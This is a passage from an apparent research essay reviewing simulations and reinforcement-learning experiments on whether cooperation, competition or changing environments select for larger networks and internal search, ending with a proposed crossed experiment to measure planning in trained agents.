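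McNally and colleagues measured selection for size as the covariance between fitness and node count within a generation. This covariance is positive when larger networks do better despite the fitness penalty for their size. In the prisoner's dilemma it peaked while cooperation was rising from zero, and in the snowdrift game it peaked when cooperation was just above 23%. At these points a network gains most by telling cooperators from defectors. Once nearly everyone cooperates, a network that always cooperates does just as well with fewer nodes. Such networks spread, defectors exploit them, and the cycle starts again.

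The results also partly supported Humphrey's ratchet. In the snowdrift game, selection for size grew stronger as responsive strategies became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, this held only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. The correlation between selection for size and the frequency of strategies resembling tit-for-tat (copy the opponent's last move) was 0.55 under that condition and −0.09 when cooperation was less common.

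The ratchet favoured memory and conditional response. Some networks retaliated only after two defections, and others cooperated at first and then switched to exploiting their partner. A network can do this without working through an opponent's possible replies before it moves. Node count measures only how complex a network's behaviour could be.

The experiment also had no ecological arm, such as one in which the same networks, with the same penalty, chose between food patches whose yields changed. Foraging might have enlarged the networks just as much. McNally and colleagues showed that cooperation is enough to select for larger networks, but not whether it does so more strongly than foraging.

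Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, studied memory in a similar setting, with populations of 100 playing the prisoner's dilemma and a 2% chance that any move would be flipped. Strategies that used the last two rounds took 61% of the population. Cooperation lasted until errors reached about 15%, when past moves became too unreliable to guide play. Each of these strategies is a table that lists a move for each of the 16 possible histories of two rounds between two players. A social game can therefore reward a longer memory without rewarding any search.

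### When larger groups discourage cleverness

dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, asked when a costly mental ability would spread through a cooperating group. They treated cognition as a single trait that lets a cooperator add more to a shared pot. If everybody already cooperates, the trait can spread when

(b_C / n) × [1 + (n − 1)R] > d

where b_C is the extra amount a cleverer cooperator adds, n is group size, R is the average relatedness to the other members and d is the cost of the trait. With b_C = 2.5 and d = 0.05, which are values that dos Santos and West used, an unrelated individual in a group of 15 gets back 0.17 and the trait spreads. In a group of 60 it gets back only 0.04, so the trait disappears. Larger groups hinder cognition here because each member's contribution is divided among more people. The division doesn't apply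 to something like knowledge of how to make a tool, which everyone can use at once.

The result changes if cleverness lets an individual take more than its share. The trait can then spread among unrelated individuals, even if it adds nothing to the shared pool, once the level of cooperation exceeds dn / [bg(n − 1)], where b is the ordinary contribution and g is how strongly cleverness helps in taking from others. With b = 0.6, g = 1 and the same cost, the threshold is about 9% in a group of 15 and 8% in a group of 60, so group size hardly matters. Similarly, the number of agents in a training run is uninformative unless we know whether skill helps them produce more or take more from each other.

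The model can't be used to compare social with ecological pressure, because cognition in it has no benefits outside the group's cooperation. dos Santos and West acknowledge that foraging and tool making might also have favoured cognition. The model also represents cognition only as a number with a fitness penalty, which could equally well stand for search, memory or strength.

### Two neurons in company and three alone

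Some social species have smaller brains than their solitary relatives. In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) varied brain size and company independently to test whether company could make up for a smaller brain. Their agents were simulated circular robots that could move, emit sound and hear each other. The robots had either two or three neurons and evolved either alone or in pairs, with ten runs of 2,000 generations for each combination.

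Agents in pairs scored higher than solitary ones, and agents with three neurons scored higher than those with two. Neither factor changed the effect of the other. The researchers were most interested in comparing two-neuron agents in pairs with three-neuron agents alone. The scores of these two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.79), but with ten runs each, that isn't strong evidence that they were equal.

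The score is a larger problem. The agents had no task, and their fitness was neural entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's activity spreads over its possible states. Evolution therefore selected directly for varied activity, which isn't necessarily useful, and a network that plans well might score poorly. The solitary agents also received no input, so the pairs may have done better because they could hear something. The researchers note that in their earlier study, agents evolved with a partner that didn't respond to them could also reach high entropy. That suggests that varying input matters more than interaction.

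*How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats in groups* (2020) compared how simulated animals with different brain capacities evolved to perform a task. Fitness evolved more slowly in animals with less capacity for memory and internal computation. Extra capacity produced about the same fitness as the baseline, with more variation between runs.

### Changing the habitat

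Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022), in *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, varied climate and the number of niches (separate places to live) in a simulation without neural networks. Each simulated organism had a preferred climate and a tolerance, the range of climates it could survive. Fitness followed a bell curve with a fixed area, so doubling an organism's tolerance halved its fitness in its preferred climate. The climate either stayed constant, rose and fell in a regular cycle, or changed at random.

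In a constant climate with one niche, tolerance shrank almost to nothing, as the theory of learning predicts for unchanging conditions. With many poor-quality niches, tolerance persisted because a tolerant organism could reproduce in several places. This happened only when organisms competed within each niche, not across the whole population. Differences between places can therefore favour flexibility even when nothing changes over time. Large, rapid climate swings killed every population, but populations survived some slower swings of the same size.

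A developer comparing "varied" with "fixed" training worlds faces the same complication, since the result may depend on what varies, how fast, and who competes with whom. The model has no bearing on search, because tolerance is a fixed property of an organism and involves no decisions. Species in the model also don't adapt to one another, so it can't produce an arms race.

*Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which neural networks evolved under an energy budget. Changing environments did not reliably select for larger networks, which mostly evolved in static worlds, where energy was easier to obtain. When moved to changing worlds, these larger networks did about as well as networks that had always lived there if the changes were predictable, and better if they were not. Large networks could therefore be associated with changing environments among the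 survivors even though the changes had not made them larger. This is a serious problem for arguments like Potts's, although the researchers caution that such a simple simulation may not generalise to animals.

Some tasks are too simple for ecological or social pressure to have much effect. In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton (2026) looked for the simplest conditions in which foraging agents would start to use information from one another. The agents evolved through NEAT, a method that changes both a network's wiring and the strength of its connections. A simple network that responded to the nearest food item met the target quickly, so the agents had no need for social information. Charterton concludes that its use would require a more complex environment. Adding other agents to a task that a simple policy can solve, like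 this one or CoinRun, tells us little about social pressure.

### Crowds and hunting parties

Experiments with reinforcement learning come closer to modern AI training. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) presents a world modelled on online role-playing games, where many agents look for food and water and can attack each other. Their only reward is one point for each time step they stay alive. Once the food on a tile is eaten, it has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step, so crowded areas soon run short of food.

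Suarez and colleagues trained agents with a maximum of 16, 32, 64 or 128 alive at once, then put agents from different runs into the same world. Agents from larger populations always survived longer. But each doubling of the population also doubled the number of separately trained networks, from one to eight, so the effect of crowding can't be distinguished from that of variety among rivals in this comparison. The researchers separated the two effects on a single fixed map, where more agents led to wider exploration and more networks led to specialisation in different regions. On randomly generated maps, agents explored well whatever the population size, so varied terrain seems to have produced some of the same behaviour as crowding.

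Suarez and colleagues describe competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", meaning that rivals make a rich environment more demanding but can't make up for a poor one. Their agents had very simple networks, in which a single linear layer processed a view of nearby tiles before the outputs. Such networks can do little search, so better survival in larger populations probably came from better responses.

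Experiments can also compare a learning opponent with a fixed one. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), agents that learned Pong against another learner developed more robust strategies than agents that learned against a hard-wired program. The court is the same in every match, so the difference comes from the opponent, but it could be due to the learner's more varied play, its rising skill or its adaptation to the agent it plays.

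*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) kept network size fixed and varied the social conditions of a hunt. One, two or three predators chased one prey animal around a square arena. The predators' acceleration was 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's. A catch earned a reward for either all the predators or only the one that made it. Each agent learned separately and treated the others as part of the environment.

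Predators that were faster than the prey or equally fast almost always caught it, even alone, so cooperation helped little. Slower predators rarely succeeded alone but did much better in groups. When two slower predators shared the reward, one chased the prey while the other took a different route and blocked its escape, but when they did not share it, both chased. Ten people then controlled the prey with a joystick, and larger groups of predators still caught it more often.

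Biologists have often taken this division of roles as a sign of large brains and an understanding of other minds. Tsutsui and colleagues reproduced similar behaviour with a short hand-written rule, based mainly on which predator was closer to the prey and whether the distance was below a threshold. Their trained networks also seemed to represent distances. The result shows that search was unnecessary, though the networks may still have done some. The arena had no obstacles, and Mugan and MacIver had found that habit does about as well as planning on open ground, so the result might differ for hunting among obstacles.

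### A crossed experiment

None of these experiments varies the world and the opponents separately while measuring internal search. OpenAI removed the random walls from hide-and-seek but kept the learning opponents. A fuller experiment would train agents in every combination of fixed or varied worlds and fixed or learning opponents.

The task should be one that a simple rule can't solve, unlike Charterton's. A pursuit game in a half-open arena would work, especially if some mistakes were permanent, as in Sokoban. All agents would start untrained, because the evolved networks in *Big Brains and Changing Environments* carried over gains from earlier worlds. The design also needs a control that falls between a fixed opponent and a learning one. Researchers could save successive versions of an opponent as it trains against one agent, then train a second agent against them in the same order. The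 second agent would face the same variety and rising skill, but the opponent would not be adapting to it.

| | One frozen opponent | Recorded series of opponents | Opponent that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 10,000 starting positions | 100 versions, 100 starting positions each | 100 versions, 100 starting positions each |
| Many layouts | 10,000 layouts | 100 versions, 100 layouts each | 100 versions, 100 layouts each |

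Each of the six conditions has 10,000 distinct task instances, so the number of instances can't explain a difference between conditions. The network's size, memory, number of updates and computation per move would also be the same in each. The learning opponent needs additional compute for its own updates, and the researchers would have to report that compute separately.

In the budget model of Hubinger and colleagues, N counts only instances that need different policies, so conditions with equal numbers of instances can differ in N. Researchers could estimate N by training specialist agents on single instances and counting how many specialists it takes to do well on all the others. If N predicts the amount of search equally well in all six conditions, it doesn't matter whether the variety came from ecological or social sources.

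After training, every agent would play the same unfamiliar layouts against the same unfamiliar opponents. Researchers would then read and alter the agents' plans, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. They could measure how often an agent's moves change to match an altered plan, then subtract how often a random alteration of the same size produces the same change. A network can hold one intended route without considering any other, so researchers would also need to test whether it compares routes. They could make the preferred route look worse inside the network and check whether it switches to the next best.

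Each condition would also need many runs, because Lange and Sprekeler found that identical conditions can produce both networks that learn and networks that don't. If search appeared in 50% of runs in one condition and 80% in another, the difference with 20 runs of each would be only about twice its standard error. The six conditions would therefore need well over 120 runs in total.

| Result | What it would favour |
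|---|---|
| More search with many layouts, whatever the opponent | Ecological pressure |
| More search with recorded and learning opponents alike | Variety or rising skill among opponents, without co-adaptation |
| More search only with opponents that learn | Co-adaptation, as in Humphrey's ratchet |
| More search only with many layouts and learning opponents together | Competition as a magnifier of a rich environment |
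| Higher scores but no more search | A larger or better stock of learned responses |
| Much search in every condition | The game's own demands, as in Sokoban |

If search never appeared, the result would be hard to interpret. The pressures might have been too weak, or training might have been too short to produce it, just as hide-and-seek agents trained on small batches never learned to defend against ramps.

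The design would not test human-written text, the remaining possible source of social pressure. Researchers could test it by repeating the six conditions with a pretrained language model. If the model already searched before its first match, it would have learned to do so by predicting text, and the games could show only whether further pressure strengthens that ability.

The same experiment could also test whether evidence from brains applies to networks. One version would train networks of fixed size by gradient descent, and another would use an evolutionary algorithm like that of McNally and colleagues, in which networks can grow but each node reduces fitness. If the conditions that produced the largest evolved networks also produced the most search under gradient descent, brain size would be a more useful guide to training than it now appears. If the conditions ranked differently on these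 two measures, a correct explanation of primate brain size could still lead a developer to choose the wrong training method.
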